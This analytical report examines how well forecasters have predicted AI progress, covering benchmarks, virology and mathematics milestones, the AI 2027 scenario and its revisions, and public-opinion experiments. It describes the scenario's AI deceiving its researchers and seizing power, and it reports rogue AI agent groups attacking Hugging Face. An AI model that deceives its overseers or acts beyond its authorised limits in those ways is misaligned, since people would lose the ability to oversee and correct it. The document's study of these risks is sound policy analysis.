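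The 1.5% estimate holds up better than most conditional estimates. The experts gave it on the assumption that AI would meet the threshold in an evaluation in early 2026, and o3 had met it well before then. But nobody can check the estimate. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, a forecaster who said 0.3% will score only slightly better than one who said 1.5%, because a year without one is only about 1% more likely under the lower estimate. The experts' error about when AI would meet the threshold doesn't show whether their estimate of the epidemic risk was too high or too low.

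### Mathematics and time horizons in 2026

LEAP, the Institute's continuing panel, asked about famous mathematical problems after these surprises, so its members could have learned from them. In August and September 2025, 277 experts forecast whether AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

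AI solved one within a year of the survey. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found by working with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

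Judged only on whether AI did this by the end of 2027, the median expert's 10% forecast scores 0.81 on the Brier scale. The official score could be very different, because the organisers will count the event only if the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution and most of a five-member panel of mathematicians agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably indispensable. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. If it reports no solution by the end of 2027, the question resolves "No" for that date and the same forecast scores 0.01.

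Many panellists who gave low probabilities had mentioned the waiting period, so the 10% was partly a forecast about the Clay Institute's procedures. But some also wrote that the current kind of AI could not do creative work at this level, or that solving such problems would need entirely new architectures. Those claims look wrong now, whatever the institute decides.

The experts had disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least even odds by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. Past accuracy would not have helped an outsider choose between them. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public by their records in other forecasting studies and found that the less accurate ones tended to expect faster progress on the Millennium problems. The relationship was weak, but following the better forecasters would have moved an outsider slightly away from the right answer.

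On the forecasting website Metaculus, 87 people gave a 0.1% chance that an AI system would solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems before July 2025 (Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023)). None did, so the forecast scored almost perfectly, but the first such solution came just fourteen months after the deadline. On a stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), 14 forecasters had a median of December 2033. It requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. That question is still open, though 2033 now looks late.

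The people building the system were also surprised. OpenAI had put its model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, and the researcher Noam Brown said afterwards, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026)).

LEAP's forecasts for METR's time horizons cover a shorter period, and there was a past trend to extrapolate. In spring 2026, the median forecast for the 80% horizon at the end of the year was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 among experts and 3 among the public. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes in May, already above the public's forecast. Growth from that level would bring the horizon to 6.7 hours at the end of December if it doubled every seven months, or about 12 if it doubled every four. For the experts' forecast to be right, the horizon would have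 to grow by only a tenth in nearly eight months. The forecasts will probably prove too low by a factor of two or more, although METR's change of tasks in November may complicate the official answer.

### Where forecasters expected too much

Forecasters also overestimate often enough to matter, mostly on questions that don't involve benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. In 2019 the American funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. The forecasts showed no overall bias because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' market value, though that difference could be due to chance.

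When forecasters in this tournament were too optimistic, they were usually far too optimistic. More than half of the results that fell below their median forecasts also fell below their 10th percentiles. If the forecasters had been well calibrated, only about a fifth would have.

Overall, the forecasts were only slightly more accurate than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely, and about 30% of them were less accurate than that. Even with cash prizes, they fell short of Metaculus's usual standard. Some of the indicators were also poor measures of AI progress. One tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another counted the papers posted in six months, which depends partly on conference deadlines. The overestimates on those questions are therefore weaker evidence about AI than the underestimates on benchmarks.

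A survey of forecasts for 2025 shows a similar split, with some improvement. Its 421 respondents came mostly through the newsletter and social media posts of a group called AI Digest. They were not typical, since half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The figures below are from *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI.

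| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
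| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and a third, on software, was too high. The one large miss was on the hacking benchmark, the closest of the five to measuring a dangerous capability. Epoch AI suggests this happened because some respondents neglected the trend and others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might bring scrutiny.

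Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models during the year. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time, and most of the error comes from the 30% forecast. Three questions make a very small sample, and a company can raise a rating out of caution without having measured a change. However, the expert study also underestimated AI capabilities in biology.

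Forecasters most clearly overestimated public concern about AI. People who worry about AI expected other Americans to become worried much faster than they did, and in 2025 hardly any Americans named technology as the country's main problem. Forecasters of AI progress have a poor record of predicting when the public will become concerned, which matters to anyone planning a campaign around that moment.

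### The dates company leaders gave

Murphy and colleagues write that the leaders of the main AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much sooner than the median expert on Murphy's panel expected. Most of that period is still ahead, but the deadlines for some older predictions have passed. In April 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in an interview that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. The two years ended in April 2026. In November, AI models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's tests, according to Newsroom America, so Musk's prediction was wrong on any ordinary reading.

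Predictions about jobs have had the same problem. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural-network pioneer who then worked part-time at Google, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton extended a forecast about reading scans to the whole profession, but reading scans is only one part of a radiologist's job.

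Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was nearly right about when a Millennium problem would be solved, though a competitor solved it first. In January 2025 he said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one, perhaps within "a year or year and a half". The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI published a solution about two months after that period ended. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about such problems. LEAP's more cautious panellists tended to ignore Hassabis's statement or dismiss it as corporate talk.

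These hits and misses don't measure how accurate leaders' forecasts are overall. Leaders seldom attach probabilities to their dates, which rules out a Brier score, and people remember the boldest statements best. A fair test would need a list of every dated prediction a leader made, compiled before anyone knew the outcomes. Until such a list exists, a leader's date is best treated as a statement from a well-informed person with a commercial interest.

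### Test scores, usable capabilities and harm

Many arguments about whether forecasters were right come from confusing benchmark scores, usable capabilities and harm. A benchmark score is a result on a fixed set of tasks. A usable capability is something people can get done with an AI system in ordinary conditions. Harm is damage that follows when someone uses the capability or when the system acts on its own.

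In the virology study, o3's result was a benchmark score. Enabling half of non-experts to synthesise influenza would be a usable capability, which also requires a laboratory, materials and the manual skill to follow the instructions. An epidemic would be the harm, and it would also require someone who wants to cause one, gets past the screening of DNA orders and produces something that spreads. Even supposing that AI matched the virologists, the median expert put the chance of such an epidemic in 2028 at 1.5%. That risk is still serious, because an increase of 1.2 percentage points in the yearly chance of at least 100,000 deaths amounts to an average of at least 1,200 more deaths a year.

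Benchmarks run ahead because they tend to test the kind of work that training improves fastest. Developers have made much of their recent progress with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers succeed. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and such problems are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. RE-Bench was meant to track the automation of AI research, but Epoch AI notes that its tasks are tidy, with quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once.

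The size of the gap is uncertain. Naam's estimate of more than a hundredfold, described earlier, compared the best model available in September with the companies' internal figures. Naam also made a fairer comparison, using the same models on both sides, and the time horizon inferred from benchmarks was still 33 times as long as the one for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

Revenue growth suggests that usefulness does not always lag behind test scores. The three companies' combined revenue rate grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, based on Epoch AI's corrected starting figure, and even forecasters who expected very fast progress had predicted only about half the final amount. Some of that money may reflect trials and enthusiasm, but customers probably would not have spent so much if models had improved only on tests.

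### What past underestimates allow a campaigner to claim

A campaigner can fairly say that respected forecasters, both superforecasters and specialists, have repeatedly underestimated the chance of AI achievements that then happened. The examples cover general knowledge, mathematics, hacking and virology. A panel's late median forecast is therefore a weak reason for a government to delay preparing. In virology, AI had passed the threshold before the researchers could publish the forecast, and a minister who relied on the experts' dates would have been planning for the 2030s.

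In 2025, forecasters did well on several benchmarks where they could extrapolate from recent scores. They did much worse on all-or-nothing thresholds, such as matching the best virologists or solving a famous problem, where there was little or no trend to follow. Many dangerous capabilities are thresholds of this kind.

The record does not show that the earliest forecast is the right one. Musk's was wrong, and in the 2025 survey the people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast no better than those who expected them later. The studies also have hardly any resolved questions about harm, so they do not show that experts underestimate it. A forecaster can predict that AI will reach a test score five years later than it does and still be right, or even too pessimistic, about the consequences.

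Some advocates would go further and shift every panel's date a few years earlier to allow for the usual error. This works only if the forecasters have not already made that adjustment. The 421 respondents in 2025 predicted faster progress on software repairs than occurred, so shifting their forecast towards even faster progress would have made it less accurate.

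## The AI 2027 scenario from publication to Senate testimony

Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates more often and more publicly than most forecasters. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was published on 3 April 2025 and describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo had worked on forecasting at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland held first place on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style, which probably helped it reach readers outside the field.

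### What happens in the scenario

OpenBrain automates its programming in early 2027 and then its research. In a summary, the AI Futures Project says superhuman coders make AI research 4 times as fast, superhuman AI researchers 25 times, and superintelligence 2,000 times. This acceleration is how the story gets from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year.

China, which is short of computing power, steals OpenBrain's best model. Meanwhile, the company's AI develops goals of its own and lies to the researchers who might expose them. When the public finds out, the company and senior defence officials must choose whether to continue or go back to a weaker model.

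AI 2027 has two endings. If OpenBrain races on, the government hands more and more work to the AI, which waits until it has enough robots and then kills everyone with a biological weapon. If OpenBrain slows down, outside researchers help build a superintelligence that obeys its owners, and a small committee of executives and officials gains power over humanity's future. Kokotajlo and his co-authors described the scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and said their goal was predictive accuracy.

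### How the authors arrived at 2027

The timeline depends on when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any programming task its best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* estimates that date in two ways. The first extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the task length such a coder would need. The second starts from the date when AI should reach the top score on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems, and adds the time needed to close the gaps between that benchmark and real work.

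With Lifland's estimates, the first method gave a median of 2027 and the second 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the models might be wrong or incomplete, and his range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. Two other forecasts published alongside his had medians of 2028 and 2033. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) describes 2027 as "one of the most likely years" in all the models. So 2027 was a modal year, which comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates.

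Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2027 when the team began drafting in January 2024. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028 and gave the second method as the main reason. The research for the scenario had therefore moved its lead author's median past the year in the title. Lifland's median for the same milestone was 2031.

Eli Lifland said in an August 2026 interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that the team had tried to depict what it thought most likely on the main points, but then had to fill in details it knew were improbable. He thought there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that an AI would adopt the particular goals it has in the story.

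A correction to the second method in May 2025 moved Lifland's median from 2028 to 2030. *Comments on AI 2027* had already argued that forecasters using this approach tend to find more gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. One of the AI 2027 forecasters replied that earlier benchmarks had more obviously fallen short of real programming work, but agreed that the team should take the warning seriously.

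### Readers in Washington

The scenario reached the White House within weeks. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because if China did not pause too, Americans could end up subject to Chinese AI.

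That was unusual access for a small nonprofit, but Vance did not draw the lesson the nonprofit might have hoped for. AI 2027 describes a race with China that leads OpenBrain to cut corners on safety, while Vance saw that race as a reason to doubt that America could stop.

### The dates move later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published on 31 December 2025, replaced the two original methods. It put full automation of coding about three to five years later than they had, largely because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Their personal forecasts changed less, because they had never relied completely on the original methods.

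The table gives their medians. An "automated coder" is a system that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, a slightly lower bar than the 2025 "superhuman coder" milestone. Artificial general intelligence here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI |
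|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2030 (superhuman coder) | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

Over a longer period these shifts look small. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was about 2070 in 2018 and 2030 by late 2020.

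### "Officially postponed"

Kokotajlo acknowledged in November 2025 that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and gave his timeline as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry's claims, treated this kind of revision as a retraction in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it came out, and now claimed that the United States had built its AI policy and much of its economy around a fantasy. According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI policy, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods".

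After the December model came out, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and press reports gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Inc reported that the expert had predicted the end of humanity in 2027. In the scenario, people die in only one of the two endings, and only after superintelligence has arrived and built its robots.

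The AI Futures Project replied on 27 January 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, writing that it had never been confident of 2027. It accused several outlets of comparing an old modal year with a new median, or with the new model's output from median inputs. Some had also attributed the dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although the website used Lifland's estimates by default.

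Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence had moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half, rather than the seven years that a change from 2027 to 2034 suggests.

Their claim to have made their uncertainty clear is weaker. *The AI 2027 Report* (2025), a blog's copy of the introduction from May 2025, opens with a prediction about superhuman AI "over the next decade" and calls the scenario "our best guess". Most people would take a best guess under the title *AI 2027* to mean that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027. The introduction also described the scenario as "one of many possible futures", but readers could learn that the medians were later only from the footnotes or the supplementary forecast. A sentence explaining that 2027 was the modal year appeared on the main page only on 22 November 2025, more than seven months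 after publication.

The authors could have foreseen the misunderstanding. Alexander announced the scenario on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in a post titled *Introducing AI 2027* and subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". *Comments on AI 2027* objected to the title in the month of publication because the authors' medians were later. In their January reply, the authors conceded that they had not reported the old medians "very prominently". The title was more misleading about Lifland's forecast, whose median was four years after 2027, than about Kokotajlo's, whose median was one year after.

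Marcus is right that a story this detailed was very unlikely to come true as written, and Lifland agrees. Marcus offers less evidence for his larger charge, that the scenario influenced national policy. He cites Vance's mention of the scenario, enthusiastic podcasts and a resemblance to Washington's talking points, but does not name a decision that officials made because of it. Investors also had other reasons to expect powerful AI soon, since before the scenario appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence within five years.

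Marcus also wrote that such AI was not coming in President Trump's second term "and never was". That term ends in January 2029. A median forecast after that date does not support such a definite claim, and by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median was only about half a year after the term's end.

### Grading the first year

The pace of a detailed scenario can at least be checked against events. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. It judged that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed overall, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

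| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of the 80% time horizon | 1 | 1.04, or 0.66 against the published graph |

The last row has two results because the graph the authors first shared contained an error and showed faster growth than their model predicted. Actual progress matched the model but fell well behind the graph. Anyone who used the graph to persuade a politician would have overstated the forecast without knowing it.

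The overall figure of 65% depends on how the authors combined the results. The mean for the 15 individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors preferred a lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative than capabilities. They were assessing their own predictions, so choosing the less flattering figure counts in their favour.

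The scenario allows about 21 months from publication to the start of 2027, when coding automation is close, and about 33 months to superintelligence. At 65% of that pace, those periods become 32 and 51 months, and the same events run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

By August, with newer data, they put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. Their biggest error was expecting AI to become a much more prominent issue in an opinion survey, which showed no change. They suspect that they chose a poor measure, but the forecasts in the 2025 forecasting survey described earlier were also too high.

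### Why the forecasts came back

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explained why the project's forecasters had moved their medians earlier again. METR had published revised measurements and results for new models, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. On a plain exponential trend, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

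The authors knew how much depended on such judgements, and by August they had added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they trust most, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

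The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead, lists Kokotajlo's inputs as a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That works out to 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4 in an April survey, and starting from that number brings the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who valued AI were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030.

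Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same answer, but he chose the inputs for each, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The authors admit that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

The August update also settled whether the forecast dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, a question that mattered politically. The authors had never been clear about this, and some had been assuming one thing while their published notes implied the other. From then on, all their forecasts described what would happen if companies went as fast as was technically feasible.

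### From a prediction to a programme

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Rival powers enforce the deal partly by threatening to destroy one another's computing capacity.

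In the launch post, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explained that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this scenario if the two governments had not acted. The new title could mislead readers in the opposite direction from the old one, since someone who remembers *AI 2027* and sees only the new name could easily conclude that the group has postponed its prediction by thirteen years.

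Later that month more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop ways to "pace the frontier", meaning to control how fast the most advanced AI improves. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, responded in August with four options for domestic rules:

- a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, as a stopgap;
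- minimum shares of computing power for other work, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company publishes;
- a limit on which models companies may use to automate AI research, for example only those that finished training at least nine months earlier;
- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce.

The authors would start with the simplest option, move to either the second or the third, and work towards the last. They consider a risk limit ideal but also the hardest option to run well. The details of such a limit matter a lot. Under their example of less than 1% existential risk a month, a company that stayed just below the limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11%.

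None of these rules depends on a forecast coming true in a particular year, but the forecast matters for deciding when to start them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated in November that capping the share of computing power used to improve capabilities at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They expect that a year would not be enough by itself to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

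### The testimony

Kokotajlo appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, at a hearing called "Rogue AI". His five-minute statement did not mention *AI 2027*. This time he gave his uncertainty along with the date. He told the senators that it was unclear when companies would succeed in automating AI research, that it could happen "any year now", and that his personal guess was about a 50% chance by the end of 2028.

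Kokotajlo then asked for far more openness from AI companies. He said that OpenAI had suffered several incidents with rogue groups of AI agents but had let METR investigate only one of them, giving it six days on the company's premises. He also asked the government to move computing power away from AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each devote about half of their computing power to this research, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share.

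Kokotajlo's main evidence was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July, which was also the hearing's central example. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony from METR's president, Chris Painter, that about 700 agents took part. Kokotajlo used the attack to make his forecast concrete, saying that automated research would involve groups of agents hundreds of times larger and that people might not notice if those groups went wrong.

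The senators' main objection was that China would keep developing AI if America slowed down. Vance had raised it sixteen months earlier, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both shared the worry. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the country's internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. The committee's chairman, Josh Hawley, was more interested in making companies pay for the damage their systems cause.

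### Access gained and credibility spent

The scenario very probably helped Kokotajlo get policymakers' attention. It brought his argument to the vice president within weeks, and the later revisions did not stop the Senate from inviting him to testify. But he was also a former OpenAI employee who had resigned in protest, and the Hugging Face attack had given senators a reason to invite people like him, so nobody can tell how much the scenario contributed to his invitation. He still had not won the argument about China, which had barely changed between the scenario reaching the vice president and his Senate testimony.

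The group lost standing with people it needed to persuade, including at least one White House adviser if Marcus's account is right. Most of that loss was avoidable. The forecasters' record for 2025 was respectable, and forecasters should change a median when new evidence arrives. They lost trust because many readers had taken the title as a firm date, so an ordinary revision looked like an admission of error. One sentence about the medians at the top of the page in April 2025 would have made it harder to portray the revision that way, though it might also have made people less eager to share the scenario.

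If the scenario had been renamed "AI 2030" after the first revision, the title would have been out of date again by April 2026, when Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence moved to about mid-2029.

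## Whether shorter timelines change what the public wants

*AI 2027* reached senior politicians, but campaigners also hope that forecasts with near dates will sway voters. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite halt to developing the most advanced AI, argued in *Enough about AI timelines* that most forecast updates make no difference to a strong campaign. The post still called a good timeline estimate worthwhile "as a tool for outreach" and gave *AI 2027* as the example.

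The hope that shorter timelines will change what the public wants depends on three steps. A near date has to make the risk feel close, that feeling has to make people worry, and the worry has to make them want the government to act. Much of the effect can be lost along the way. For example, if each step passes on 30% of the change before it, only 2.7% of the original change (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) reaches people's views on policy.

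### Construal level theory

The prediction that closeness matters comes from construal level theory, the idea in social psychology that people think about distant things more abstractly. Something can be distant in time, in space, socially (because it happens to people unlike oneself) or in likelihood. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. By the same reasoning, job losses expected in two years would make people think about paying the rent, while job losses in 2060 would remain an abstract idea.

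The theory is about how concretely people think, so any effect on worry or policy support needs separate evidence. Concrete thinking could even reduce support for a policy, because someone who pictures a universal basic income in practical detail may think of its cost before its purpose.

The theory has also done badly in a large retest. Calderon's team ran four experiments, one for each kind of distance, with 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. Participants chose whether to describe everyday actions by their purpose or by their steps. For example, they could describe locking a door as securing the house or as putting a key in the lock. The researchers measured the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. For distance in time, a well-known 1998 study had found an effect of 0.92, and the retest found 0.08. With the original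 effect, a random person thinking about a distant time would think more abstractly than a random person thinking about a near time in 74% of pairs. With the new effect, the figure would be 52%, where 50% would mean no difference.

The effects of spatial distance and likelihood were indistinguishable from zero. Social distance had the opposite of the predicted effect, but this effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for some answers sounding more positive than others.

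The participants' average age was under 22, and the experiments did not measure worry or political views, so closeness in time might still matter in some other way. The usual tests also involve much shorter waits than AI forecasts do. One of the most common compares one day with one year, according to *Does Temporal Distance Influence Abstraction*.

### Menon and Zhang's experiment

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether predicting an earlier arrival of transformative AI changes what people want. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The text dated this "transformative AI" to 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group received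 no date.

Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including a universal basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining.

Shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for any of these three policies, according to the abstract of the Journal of Politics article in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025). Together, the three dated groups were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different. UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), describes the increase in concern as modest and adds that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss when the researchers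 looked at each group separately.

The press release also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. This fits neither the abstract nor the result for 2060, so the abstract is the better source for campaigners to quote.

The dates also did little to change when participants themselves expected job losses. The experiment is good evidence that a short text with a near date does not raise support for these policies, but because it barely shifted participants' expectations, it is weaker evidence about people who come to believe in the near date. Menon and Zhang described Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn", and older surveys are consistent with this. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trend across time*, which draws on questions pollsters have asked since the 1950s, found that Americans did not expect job market disruption to increase with time.

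If the study's participants were split equally among its four groups, each group would have 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, researchers would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about eight percentage points between two groups. The results therefore make a large effect on policy support unlikely, but the study would usually have missed a shift of three points.

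### Whether 2026 was too early to believe

The researchers suggested that the 2060 forecast may have worried people more because it seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. *When Will AI Transform Society* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025), which surveyed 1,026 Swedes later in 2024, gives this some support. Only 28% expected AI ever to do all types of jobs as well as people, and those who did typically thought it would take more than 20 years. Most of these Swedes would have found a forecast for 2026 implausible. But 41% expected AI to cause a major increase in unemployment at some point, so a general warning about job losses would have sounded more plausible than the date.

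American evidence suggests the opposite. In 2023 the median American guessed that AI would have "general intelligence" in two years and reach human level in five, according to Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*. Someone with those expectations would have found 2026 early but not absurd, and 2060 very late. The guesses may not mean much, because people use these terms loosely. In the same research, 20% of respondents thought that some AI systems were already sentient.

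Self-interest can't easily explain the result. A 45-year-old participant would be 81 in 2060, so people worried about their own jobs should have reacted least to that date. Participants may have been thinking of their children, or the result may be a fluke. Comparing three groups with a control group at the usual 5% threshold carries up to about a 14% chance of at least one false positive. A significant result for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2026 also don't show that the two dates had different effects.

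Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how credible participants found the forecast, which would have helped to settle this. Participants who doubted the earliest date were right, at least about teachers and nurses, whom AI has not replaced as of late 2026.

The experiment does not show whether people would react differently to a date for a dangerous capability. Voters may think laws about job losses are less urgent than laws about an epidemic, because governments can ease job losses afterwards. Participants also read only one short text, whereas a campaign repeats its message for months, and they gave opinions rather than votes. They answered before the AI systems of 2026 existed, and a date two years away may be easier to believe now that AI has solved famous mathematical problems.

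### Experiments on other messages about AI

Zhang had found something similar in three earlier experiments. Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) reports that telling people about workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers. Zhang had also expected that people who learned how many jobs machines would take might blame foreigners less. But participants kept their anti-immigration and anti-trade views even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater risk to jobs, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019).

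An average effect near zero can hide changes in opposite directions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about automation's likely effects on the labour market. The information reduced their concerns, but its effect on the policies they wanted depended on their prior beliefs, and some groups moved in opposite directions. A forecast that dangerous AI will arrive soon could likewise alarm some readers and make others dismiss the source.

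The largest of these experiments did change what people wanted from politicians. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in October and November 2024. Participants read either no statement or an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. The pessimistic politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.

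In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions. The table shows the percentage-point change each statement caused.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

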